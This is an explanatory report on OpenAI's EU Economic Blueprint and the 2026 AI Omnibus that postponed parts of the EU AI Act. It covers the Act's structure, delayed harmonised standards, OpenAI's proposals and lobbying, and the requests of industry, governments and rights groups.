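# OpenAI's EU Economic Blueprint and the simplification of Europe's AI rules, 2025 to 2026

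## The AI Act and the first calls to simplify it, to April 2025

The EU Economic Blueprint is a policy paper that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2025. It asks the European Union for simpler digital rules, more computing capacity and mass training in AI skills. The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in November 2025. Its part on artificial intelligence became law in July 2026 and postponed some of the main obligations in the EU's AI Act. People discuss the two together because the law moved in a direction OpenAI had asked for, and some critics conclude that lobbying by technology companies caused the change.

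### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI systems mostly according to how they are used. It imposes no obligations on spam filters, but many on software that scores exams or examines visa applications. The European Commission's overview of the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products.

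The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but legislators scheduled its rules to begin applying in stages over three years. The table lists the original dates from the text of the law in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024).

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Eight uses, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the scraping of faces for recognition databases | 2 February 2025 |
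| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright and a public summary of training content; for models with systemic risk, risk assessment and mitigation | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, credit, policing, migration and justice | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | Telling people that they are talking to a machine; marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
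| High-risk products | AI safety components in goods that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The Act set easier terms for many AI systems and models already on the market. Under Article 111 of the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, a high-risk system on sale before August 2026 came under the rules only if its design later changed significantly, although systems for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies with general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. The power to fine model providers began in August 2026, a year after their duties did.

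The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way. The experts were still drafting the Code when OpenAI published the Blueprint in April 2025, and the Commission published the Code that July.

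### Who owes what: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants by sending each CV to an OpenAI model. The tool is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In its worked examples for companies, the European Commission classes a ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters may override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A system that only organises the contents of CVs into a searchable database can avoid this classification because that is a narrow procedural task.

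The toolmaker is the "provider" of a high-risk system because it sells the system under its own name. Before selling it, the toolmaker must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of its data to limit discriminatory results, and make the system log its activity. It must also write detailed technical documentation, give employers clear information, allow for human oversight, and reach a high level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The employer is the "deployer" and has lighter duties, mainly to oversee and monitor the system in use.

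OpenAI is the provider of the model, and obligations can apply to both the model and the tool built on it, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. OpenAI must keep technical documentation on the model and give a version to the companies that build on it; EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the two annexes that set out the contents. It must also publish a summary of the training content, which it does on its customer help page *EU AI Act*. If the model carries systemic risk, OpenAI must assess and mitigate that risk too. But the toolmaker must check whether its tool ranks women below men with the same CV, even though it did not train the model and knows much less about it than OpenAI does.

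Article 25 of the Act is meant to close that gap. The wording in force since July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the toolmaker and the supplier of an AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the toolmaker needs to comply. Under the same article, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a system for ranking applicants becomes the provider, with all the duties above, and the chatbot's maker has to cooperate. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so whether the employer gets any help can depend on a sentence in the terms of use.

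The AI Omnibus later postponed the toolmaker's duties but did not change the start date for OpenAI's duties as a model provider. OpenAI gains from the delay mainly through its customers, unless it sells a high-risk system itself.

### OpenAI's lobbying in 2022 and 2023

This division of responsibility was still undecided when OpenAI first approached EU officials. Three of its employees met the Commission in Brussels in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page White Paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports on both, using documents that TIME magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. According to the Commission's record of the June meeting, OpenAI worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default.

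OpenAI wrote in the White Paper that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, but conceded that customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also objected to a draft clause that exempted providers of general-purpose systems if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI argued that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt those that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The point about incentives is fair, and the proposal would also have left OpenAI outside the strictest rules.

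The company also asked Parliament to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text could pass for human writing. It wanted to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. It asked for narrower wording on education and employment, so that drafting exam questions or job descriptions would not count as high-risk. It agreed that a system employers rely on as a primary input to hiring decisions should be high-risk, and did not ask for relief on CV screening. It also said it would not support using GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job.

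The text moved in OpenAI's favour. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 omitted the amendment on text that seems human-written. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The enacted Annex III replaced the draft's "advertising vacancies" with the placing of "targeted job advertisements", which leaves more room for a tool that helps to write advertisements.

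It is harder to say how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because Microsoft, Google and the US government had lobbied for the same division of responsibility. *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (Open Future, 2022) quotes an October 2022 paper in which the US government called risk-management duties on every general-purpose provider "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". ChatGPT came out two months after the White Paper, and its popularity took EU legislators by surprise (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). The final law still regulated models like OpenAI's, giving them their own set of duties, lighter than those for high-risk systems. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported a separate category for such models.

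While those negotiations were going on, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London on 24 May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. TIME reported that his doubts were mainly about the high-risk category. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

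### The missing standards

The Act requires toolmakers to ensure "appropriate" human oversight and "high-quality" data, but doesn't specify how engineers should test for either. Those details are left to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it has a legal presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies. Without a standard, the duties still apply, but companies have to work out for themselves what the duties require and defend their interpretation, which is expensive for small firms and uncertain for any firm.

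The Commission had originally asked for the AI standards by the end of April 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, thought the standards bodies were unlikely to adopt them before 2026. He wrote that the committee responsible was one of the largest and most diverse in memory and had to reach consensus, and that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no existing state of the art.

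By October 2025 the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had announced emergency measures in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft with a positive result in public consultation could skip the formal vote. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. The duties on high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, so even on the accelerated schedule the toolmaker would have had to comply before the standard was available.

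This is the strongest practical argument for postponing the high-risk rules, and it holds even if the rules are not too strict. The legislators relied on it in recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, where they wrote that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The argument supports a delay, but it gives no reason to weaken a requirement once the standard for it exists.

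### The Draghi report and the Commission's turn to simplification

The political case for changing the rules came from *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report that Mario Draghi delivered in September 2024. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, wrote it at the request of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in productivity, largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and he put the extra investment needed at €750 to €800 billion a year. He named regulation as one of several causes, along with expensive energy, scarce risk capital and a single market still divided by national borders.

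He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He objected that many of these laws are precautionary and dictate business practices in advance. His example was the AI Act, which puts extra requirements on general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power that some leading models had already passed. He also cited surveys in which more than 60% of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to investment. Another estimate he cited was that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% relative to American ones. He recommended applying the GDPR more simply and uniformly and removing its overlaps with the AI Act.

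This evidence is uneven. The number of laws doesn't show what they cost, and 270 regulators comes to about ten per member state. The surveys record what managers think of regulation in general. The GDPR estimate is a real measurement, but of a different law. Draghi's case against the AI Act was a forecast, perhaps a good one. The Act had been in force for about five weeks and none of its obligations had started, so he could have no evidence of its effects.

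In January 2025 the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year programme that took Draghi's report as its starting point. It set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, an effort it called "simplification". In February it announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed a link between a company's fault and the damage. An applicant unfairly rejected by the CV-screening tool might have used both provisions. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text, which had in fact stalled. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, objected.

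The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan followed on 9 April 2025. Most of it concerned computing capacity. It set out plans for "AI factories" built around public supercomputers and up to five much larger "gigafactories" for training advanced models, and aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also promised help with the AI Act, including a service desk for companies with questions, and said it would ask businesses where legal uncertainty was holding them back. It did not propose changing the law until that November, when it traced its commitment to a "clear, simple and innovation friendly implementation" of the Act back to this plan.

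OpenAI published the Blueprint in the same month as the plan. In arguing for simpler rules, OpenAI cited Draghi, the Commission's own adviser, for the view that Europe's regulatory environment "is often too complex".

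## What OpenAI proposed in the Blueprint and its second edition

OpenAI released the Blueprint in early April 2025. Gülen (2025) wrote about it in *OpenAI lays out its grand AI blueprint for Europe* on 8 April, a day before the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan. The Blueprint and the Action Plan have a lot in common, but they came out too close together for either to be a reply to the other.

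OpenAI grouped its proposals under four principles. The table lists the main proposals, taken from OpenAI's own summary and two detailed press accounts, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs* and PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*.

| Principle | Proposal | Figure or date |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data, energy and talent | More computing capacity, mainly for running AI models | At least 300% more by 2030 |
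| | A "Green AI Grid": faster permits for renewable energy and carbon-neutral AI infrastructure | 2030 |
| | Shared "data spaces" for health, industry, environment and public data | 2027 |
| Streamlined rules | A single legal form for start-ups, covering company law, tax and compliance | 2026 |
| | A fund for AI pilot projects | €1 billion |
| | An "AI Readiness Officer" in each member state, and a yearly ranking of the states | 2027 for the officers |
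| Wide adoption | Free online courses in basic AI skills, in all official EU languages | 100 million people by 2030 |
| | "AI Literacy Ambassadors", such as teachers, influencers and entrepreneurs | 10,000 by 2030 |
| | Tax credits or subsidies for AI investment, especially by smaller firms | No figure |
| Responsible development | An EU-funded initiative to design AI applications with people aged 13 to 17 | No figure |
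| | A voluntary EU code for child-friendly AI design | No figure |
| | An AI Awareness Day and a prize for responsible innovation | Yearly for the day |

### How large the numbers are

OpenAI's target of a 300% rise by 2030 means quadrupling capacity, but PYMNTS and the IT company TTMS, in *OpenAI’s Economic Blueprint for Europe*, both reported it as "tripling". The mistake makes the target look the same as the one in the European Commission's action plan, which is to triple data centre capacity. Quadrupling by 2030 would require growth of about 32% a year, while tripling over five to seven years would require between 17% and 25%.

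The two targets may still be closer than those rates suggest, because OpenAI's is for computing capacity and the Commission's is for data centres, whose size the industry usually measures in electrical power. New chips do more computing with the same electricity. If chips became twice as efficient, data centres with three times the power could do six times the computing, and the Commission's target would be more ambitious. The Commission has since proposed a law to expand this capacity, as Digital Watch's *EU proposes Cloud and AI Development Act* describes.

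OpenAI wanted the new capacity mainly for inference, or running a finished model to answer users. It presented this as a complement to the EU's AI factories, which it described as focused on training. Europe needs both. Training capacity lets European firms build their own models, while inference capacity is most useful to companies that already have popular models, which in 2025 were mostly American.

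The €1 billion fund equals 0.5% of the €200 billion that the Commission hopes to mobilise for AI through InvestAI, a programme it launched in February 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI's fund would pay for pilot projects, whereas InvestAI includes €20 billion for gigafactories.

OpenAI's largest target was to train 100 million people by the end of 2030. The EU had 452 million inhabitants in January 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Where in the EU is the population growing the most?*), so this would be 22% of the population, counting infants and pensioners. Reaching the target would have meant training nearly 50,000 people a day from the day OpenAI proposed it. How hard that is depends on what counts as training, and OpenAI's summary sets no minimum. An hour of video for each person would be feasible, but a course that changes how people work would be a much larger undertaking.

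### What OpenAI said about regulation

OpenAI said it supported the AI Act's central aim of making AI systems safe, but it objected to the number of rules and regulators, citing Draghi's counts of both. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called on EU policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI". OpenAI hoped for a "Digital Simplification Package", according to heise's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU*.

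According to PYMNTS, OpenAI wanted the EU to keep the rules that help AI grow and revise those that do not. That goes much further than removing duplicate rules. For example, a rule against discrimination in hiring software might never help AI grow, but there would still be good reasons to have it.

OpenAI's most specific complaint was about data protection. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI had faced problems with several of them, including a multimillion-euro fine in Italy in 2024. Amending the AI Act would not have solved this problem, which arose under the GDPR.

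The concrete proposals would do little to simplify anything. PYMNTS lists four under the principle of streamlined rules, and three of them would add a fund, a ranking and 27 national officers. The fourth, a legal form for start-ups, would replace many sets of rules with one, but those rules are mostly company and tax law.

OpenAI's summary contains no request to postpone the AI Act, shorten its list of high-risk uses or relax the duties on general-purpose models, and The Decoder, heise, PYMNTS and Gülen do not report one. The summary could have omitted such a request, but reporters would probably have noticed a demand to delay the EU's main AI law. The postponement in the AI Omnibus therefore went beyond anything OpenAI is known to have asked for in this paper.

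### The argument for it

The case for the Blueprint starts from the idea that a country gains from a general technology mainly by using it, regardless of where it was invented. Only 13.5% of EU businesses were using AI. Gülen cites a 150-fold fall in the price per token (the small unit of text that a model reads or writes) between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If cost was becoming less of an obstacle, skills, computing capacity and legal certainty mattered more.

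Europe was about to spend heavily on capacity. OpenAI argued that much of that money would be wasted if a bank or hospital could not tell which regulator might object to how it used the capacity. It cited the line that a house divided against itself cannot stand, and warned that unless the problem was fixed, investors would put their money elsewhere, perhaps into projects "backed by regimes that do not share Europe's values".

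This is a good argument for clear rules and fewer authorities interpreting them, but a weaker one for lenient rules, because strict rules can also be clear. We also cannot infer from the 13.5% figure how much regulation was to blame, especially since the AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply.

### Who would benefit, and what OpenAI offered

The Decoder warned that Europe could end up as a sales market and infrastructure provider for American AI. OpenAI stood to gain from its proposals, since people with AI training are likely customers and new inference capacity could run its models. But the proposals could still be good advice, and none of them reserves public money for OpenAI. A European competitor such as Mistral could use the same data centres and sell to the same trainees.

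The Decoder also objected that OpenAI made many demands and few commitments, and this criticism has held up better. OpenAI could cite existing work, such as bringing ChatGPT to Estonian schools. Later in 2025, it noted in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it already let customers keep their data in the EU, and said it was "interested in helping to raise" national funds for start-ups. It also ran OpenAI for Countries, a programme of agreements with governments on infrastructure, education and public services.

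OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees planned for 2026, with Microsoft and the software company SAP. SAP planned to expand its Delos Cloud to 4,000 AI processors, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI and SAP to Launch 'OpenAI for Germany' in 2026*.

Stargate Norway, outside the EU, was to be far larger. OpenAI gave a target of 100,000 processors by the end of 2026, but Nscale and Aker were expected to own the site, with OpenAI as an early customer. In January 2026, OpenAI listed the project among its contributions to Europe. That April, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity originally intended for OpenAI, which had held talks with Nscale but reached no agreement, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

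### What OpenAI asked for in Washington

OpenAI had published a similar paper for the United States in January 2025. The Decoder saw a clear contrast between the two, with export controls for America and deregulation for Europe. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) only partly supports this. OpenAI did ask Washington to restrict exports of its most advanced models to "adversary nations", but it wanted to make exports to allies easier, and most EU countries are American allies.

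OpenAI asked both governments for much the same thing on regulation, a single set of rules across a large market. Under its US proposal, companies that worked with federal agencies on safety testing would be exempt from state laws on the same risks. Verdict reports that OpenAI also asked the White House for relief from state rules, arguing that fragmented laws would help China.

The bigger difference is over who should lead. OpenAI told Americans that AI was a race their country "can and must win", and told Europeans that Europe "can and must compete" in it. In the American paper, it wrote that exports would lead allies to build AI "on US technology". In the European one, it promised AI "by Europe, in Europe, for Europe". It also wanted the US government to get other countries to recognise American standards, and to find alternatives to a "patchwork of state and international regulations"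 that could hinder American competitiveness, a description that could easily apply to the AI Act.

These positions are compatible if Europe builds applications and data centres while American companies supply the models. That division of labour is reasonable and may be the most realistic, but it falls well short of the European slogan.

The American paper also proposed requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute", a firmer obligation on the industry than any mentioned in accounts of the European one. European universities could clearly have used the compute too.

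In September 2026, OpenAI changed its position in Washington and called for binding national safety rules, a shift Euronews described as a U-turn in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). That month it also urged Washington to lead an international effort on AI standards, starting with incident reporting. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks Washington to lead a global AI standards push* that the AI Act had required such reporting since 2025.

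### Would weaker rules help European firms?

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, rejected the whole approach in *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* (2025). Social Europe published the article about two weeks after the Blueprint. It criticised the Commission's own turn to deregulation and did not mention OpenAI, but PYMNTS contrasted its argument with OpenAI's.

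Schaake and von Thun argued that deregulation was more likely to benefit the established technology giants than start-ups and smaller firms. In their view, European companies fail to grow because a few American ones control the chips, cloud services and platforms that everyone else depends on. The US government could also exploit that dependence, for example by making access to cloud computing conditional on light regulation of American firms. Schaake and von Thun wanted the EU to enforce its competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms, and to implement the AI Act. They also supported "Eurostack", an initiative to build European digital infrastructure.

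Whether weaker rules favour American firms depends on which rules the EU weakens. The argument that they do works well for the Digital Markets Act, which binds only a handful of very large companies, so weakening it helps hardly anyone else. It works less well for the AI Act's high-risk rules. A small European firm that sells a CV-screening tool has to meet the same rules as Microsoft with far fewer lawyers, so a delay could help the small firm more. The argument works better for the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on large American developers.

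OpenAI's closest answer is its support for the single legal form, which would help start-ups expand across borders but would not reduce dependence on American suppliers. Von Thun later argued in *Europe’s Tech Firms Need Regulation to Grow* that Europe needed major investment in its own technology as well as tough enforcement. He and OpenAI agree at least on the need for investment.

### Blueprint 2.0 and the "capability overhang"

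OpenAI published the second edition, *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0*, on 28 January 2026, two months after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. It shifts the emphasis from building capacity to using it. The infrastructure recommendations no longer have numerical targets, and the main subject is the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI models can do and what people use them for.

OpenAI measured this gap with data from ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription. For each country, it counted the reasoning tokens the median Plus user used in a month. Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI calls this "thinking capabilities" and treats it as a sign of advanced use. It also measured the share of each country's population that used ChatGPT at all.

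By OpenAI's measure, a user at the 95th percentile worldwide used about seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and the leading countries used three times as much per person as the lagging ones. The EU was 17% above the global average, although nine member states fell below it. Differences within the EU were modest, with the most intensive country using about 40% more than the least intensive.

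The measure has serious weaknesses. It leaves out free users, company accounts and every competing product, and its results depend on who subscribes. OpenAI found intensive use but relatively few users in Poland, Greece and Italy, and less intensive use but relatively more users in the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Malta. This is probably because early users tend to be specialists and average use falls as ordinary people join, as OpenAI partly acknowledges. A country could therefore drop in the ranking because AI had spread more widely.

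Reasoning tokens also measure how much work the model does, which is different from how much value the user gets. OpenAI equates seven times more thinking with seven times more computing power. A person who asks a vague question and has to repeat it three times may use more tokens than one who gets the answer at once. OpenAI's product decisions also affect token use. In August 2025 Altman wrote that the share of Plus users using reasoning models each day had risen from 7% to 24%, as Dataconomy reported, but Europeans are unlikely to have become three times as sophisticated. In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, heise criticised OpenAI for equating this kind of use with productivity and added that more use would primarily benefit OpenAI.

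The Eurostat figures OpenAI cites are better evidence of a problem. In 2025, 55% of large EU companies used AI, compared with 17% of small ones. A year earlier, the figures were 41% and 11%. The gap grew in percentage points, as OpenAI says, but use grew proportionally faster among small companies.

OpenAI responded with a training programme for 20,000 small and medium-sized firms, supported by the travel company Booking.com. *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) lists six countries for the programme, including the UK, which is outside the EU. The company also offered €500,000 in grants for research and organisations working on young people's safety. These are real commitments, which the first edition largely lacked, but they are small. If every firm sent ten people, the programme would reach 200,000, or 0.2% of the number OpenAI had wanted the EU to train.

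It proposed much more for governments to do, including offering vouchers to help small firms and non-profits adopt AI and giving every EU worker an account with yearly credit for AI courses. It also proposed that companies estimate users' ages to protect children, without a general requirement to show identity documents.

### Support for the Omnibus

By the second edition, OpenAI openly backed the Commission's changes. It called simplification efforts "like the Omnibus agenda" essential and said any new law should have to meet a high bar. It also welcomed the Commission's steps to ease deadlines "for local players that want to compete on the world stage". That description is too narrow because the proposed delay covered high-risk systems from any country, including those that American companies sell in Europe.

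OpenAI also supported the existing framework. It had signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and said it was the first American AI developer to do so. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published at the end of July, it said it had endorsed a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. It continued to ask for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

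Its most ambitious regulatory request was a one-year mission to align "all definitions, taxonomies and thresholds" across the EU's digital laws. This would be part of the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of how those laws work together. These laws do use different terms for the same organisation. For example, an employer that uses a CV-screening tool is a "deployer" under the AI Act and usually a "controller" under the GDPR, with separate duties under each.

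But definitions also decide who has to obey a law. If two laws set different thresholds, aligning them means some companies gain or lose obligations, and OpenAI did not say which outcome the EU should choose. A year is very little time to settle that for every digital law at once, especially as the member states and the European Parliament would have to agree to any change to the legislation.

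## What companies, governments and rights groups asked for, April to November 2025

On 4 June 2025, within two months of the Blueprint, DIGITALEUROPE published *Digital simplification package* (2025), which goes through the AI Act article by article and makes much more specific demands than OpenAI's. DIGITALEUROPE is a Brussels trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies. It later wrote in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had been leading industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025.

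DIGITALEUROPE wanted each high-risk requirement to apply only 12 months after its harmonised standard was published. The EU had set a precedent in 2020, when it postponed its medical devices law by a year because of the pandemic and delays in approving the bodies that assess devices.

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to delete the Commission's power to issue "common specifications", the Act's fallback for when standards are late or inadequate. It argued that this fallback discourages companies from putting effort into standards. But without the fallback, and with no final deadline in the proposal, the start of the high-risk rules would depend entirely on the standards committees, and a requirement would never apply if its committee never finished the standard.

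Other requests would have removed duties for good. The Act makes companies register a system in a sensitive area even when they have concluded that it is not high-risk, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish registration altogether. The maker of a searchable CV database would then keep its reasoning on file and show it to an authority on request, but without the registration, the authority might not know to ask. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to stop authorities from inspecting source code, and to replace the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment with the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires. The two assessments overlap, but DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged that the fundamental rights assessment covers the whole AI system, while the data protection assessment covers only its use of personal data.

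One proposal would have helped OpenAI directly by exempting general-purpose models already on the market from most of the new duties until their makers changed them substantially. The duties on copyright and training content would still have applied.

### The stop-the-clock letter

Other groups wanted a fixed delay. In June, the German digital industry association Bitkom called for a 24-month pause, according to the civil liberties network Liberties in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025). The Commission said that month it was open to a pause if compliance tools were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

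On 3 July, executives from some of Europe's largest companies wrote to Ursula von der Leyen asking for a "two-year clock-stop". They wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, as well as the duties on general-purpose models that were due to start within a month, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The letter had 46 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Until then, large American companies had done most of the lobbying against the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

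Most of the companies named in these reports are manufacturers or other businesses that would mainly use AI or build it into products. Mistral, by contrast, develops general-purpose models and would have gained from both parts of the request. The complaint about time was fair for those models too, because the Code of Practice was still unpublished with 30 days to go. But two years was a long delay to ask for when the Commission was about to publish the code, which it did that month.

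A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet only that officials were discussing when companies should start applying the Code, possibly at the end of 2025. In September the Commission rejected calls for a pause, according to a Euronews headline that Liberties cites. On 19 November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

### The Code of Practice

The developers of general-purpose models had unusually good access to the people drafting the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that they had their own workshops. Fifteen American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made up nearly half the invitation list. About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups, took part in the wider process. Consulting the companies that will have to follow a technical code makes sense, but separate workshops also let them argue for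 lighter commitments without their critics in the room.

Despite that access, the companies disagreed. Google and other companies asked for a grace period. OpenAI announced in July that it would sign if the AI Board, where the member states are represented, approved the text. Meta refused to sign.

OpenAI presented the Code as consistent with its existing practices, such as publishing safety reports on its major models. If so, signing required relatively little change. In the same announcement, it wrote that too often "the limelight has been taken by regulation". It also asked the EU to assess how EU rules affected the availability of the inputs AI needs, including training data. This was a mild way to raise a contentious subject, since copyright and data protection law both limit what developers can train on.

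### Hacktivate AI

OpenAI next ran a policy hackathon in Brussels with Allied for Startups, a lobby group for start-ups. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating AI adoption in Europe* (2025), published on 6 October, the 65 participants included representatives of EU institutions, national governments, start-ups and large companies. The resulting report, "Hacktivate AI", contains 20 ideas.

Many of the ideas in OpenAI's "Hacktivate AI" report are about training and support, such as a network to help smaller firms adopt AI and a shared hub for public bodies. One proposal, "Relentless Harmonisation", would reduce differences between national digital rules. Another would have the EU quickly adopt existing international standards, including ISO 42001 on managing AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Hacktivate AI" report urges Europe to cut red tape*.

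The "First Adoption Grace Period" is the most important proposal for the AI Act. It would give small and medium-sized firms until 2030 to experiment with AI before all of the Act's requirements applied. That is a longer delay than the chief executives had asked for, but it would cover fewer companies. For example, an employer with 200 staff could use a CV-screening tool for years before it had to meet every duty. The Decoder pointed out that the grace period would also bring new customers to companies that sell AI tools.

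OpenAI helped to promote the proposal for a grace period without formally adopting it, so it is debatable whether this counts as the company's own demand. OpenAI organised the event and published the ideas, but attributed them to the participants. Blueprint 2.0 adopted the proposal for individual learning accounts and referred readers to the report for more ideas, but did not repeat the call for a grace period.

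### The call for evidence

On 16 September the Commission opened a call for evidence, a public consultation on its plans to simplify EU rules on data, cybersecurity and AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*. Organisations had until 14 October to respond. The Commission also held a conference on the Draghi report on 16 September, according to Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change?*. There, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

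Meta (2025) asked for the most. It wanted the EU to pause the whole AI Act, remove the duties on general-purpose models and narrow the high-risk rules. It argued that the EU should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, because the risk comes from the use. It also complained that legislators had added the duties on models after the Commission finished its impact assessment, so nobody had calculated what they would cost.

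Meta's best technical argument was about the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Meta pointed out that developers cannot measure this precisely, that the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, and that newer models can match older ones with much less computing. These are good reasons to find a better test, but not to drop the duties, because if models trained with less computing can be just as capable, the threshold may miss some that need checking.

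Meta offered weak evidence of the Act's costs. It reported that only 20% of founders expected the Act to have a positive impact, but this figure does not separate those who expected harm from those who expected no effect. It also noted that more than 70 listed companies mentioned the Act as a risk in filings to the US financial regulator, but companies have good legal reasons to list every plausible risk in those filings.

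Another technology company asked for less in *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), writing that the solution was "not an overhaul". It proposed raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations, while looking for a way to identify capable models that used fewer operations. It also wanted the duty to label AI-generated content to start at least six months after the relevant code of practice was finished. A smaller request, which could have had large effects, was to class a system as high-risk only if its provider positively stated that it was for a high-risk use. A company could then sell a general tool that many employers used to rank applicants without it being classed as high-risk, as long as the company never advertised the tool for that purpose.

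European start-up groups wanted simplification as well. In *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), European AI Forum complained of duplicate documentation and inconsistent enforcement between member states. Both problems affect small firms more than large ones. In *A simplified digital single market for innovation and growth* (2025), Allied for Startups described simplification as essential for start-ups to grow and compete.

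Governments also pressed for change. Niamh Smyth, an Irish minister, asked the Commission to link the dates for enforcing the AI Act to the availability of standards and guidance. Her paper, *Ireland's Proposed Priorities for Digital Simplification* (2025), built on Poland's work during its Council presidency and argued that regulators needed the extra certainty as much as companies did. But Ireland also wanted impact assessments before any change, and more support for the AI Board. Meta wrote that Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia had all raised the need to simplify AI rules, though that doesn't mean they supported Meta's proposals.

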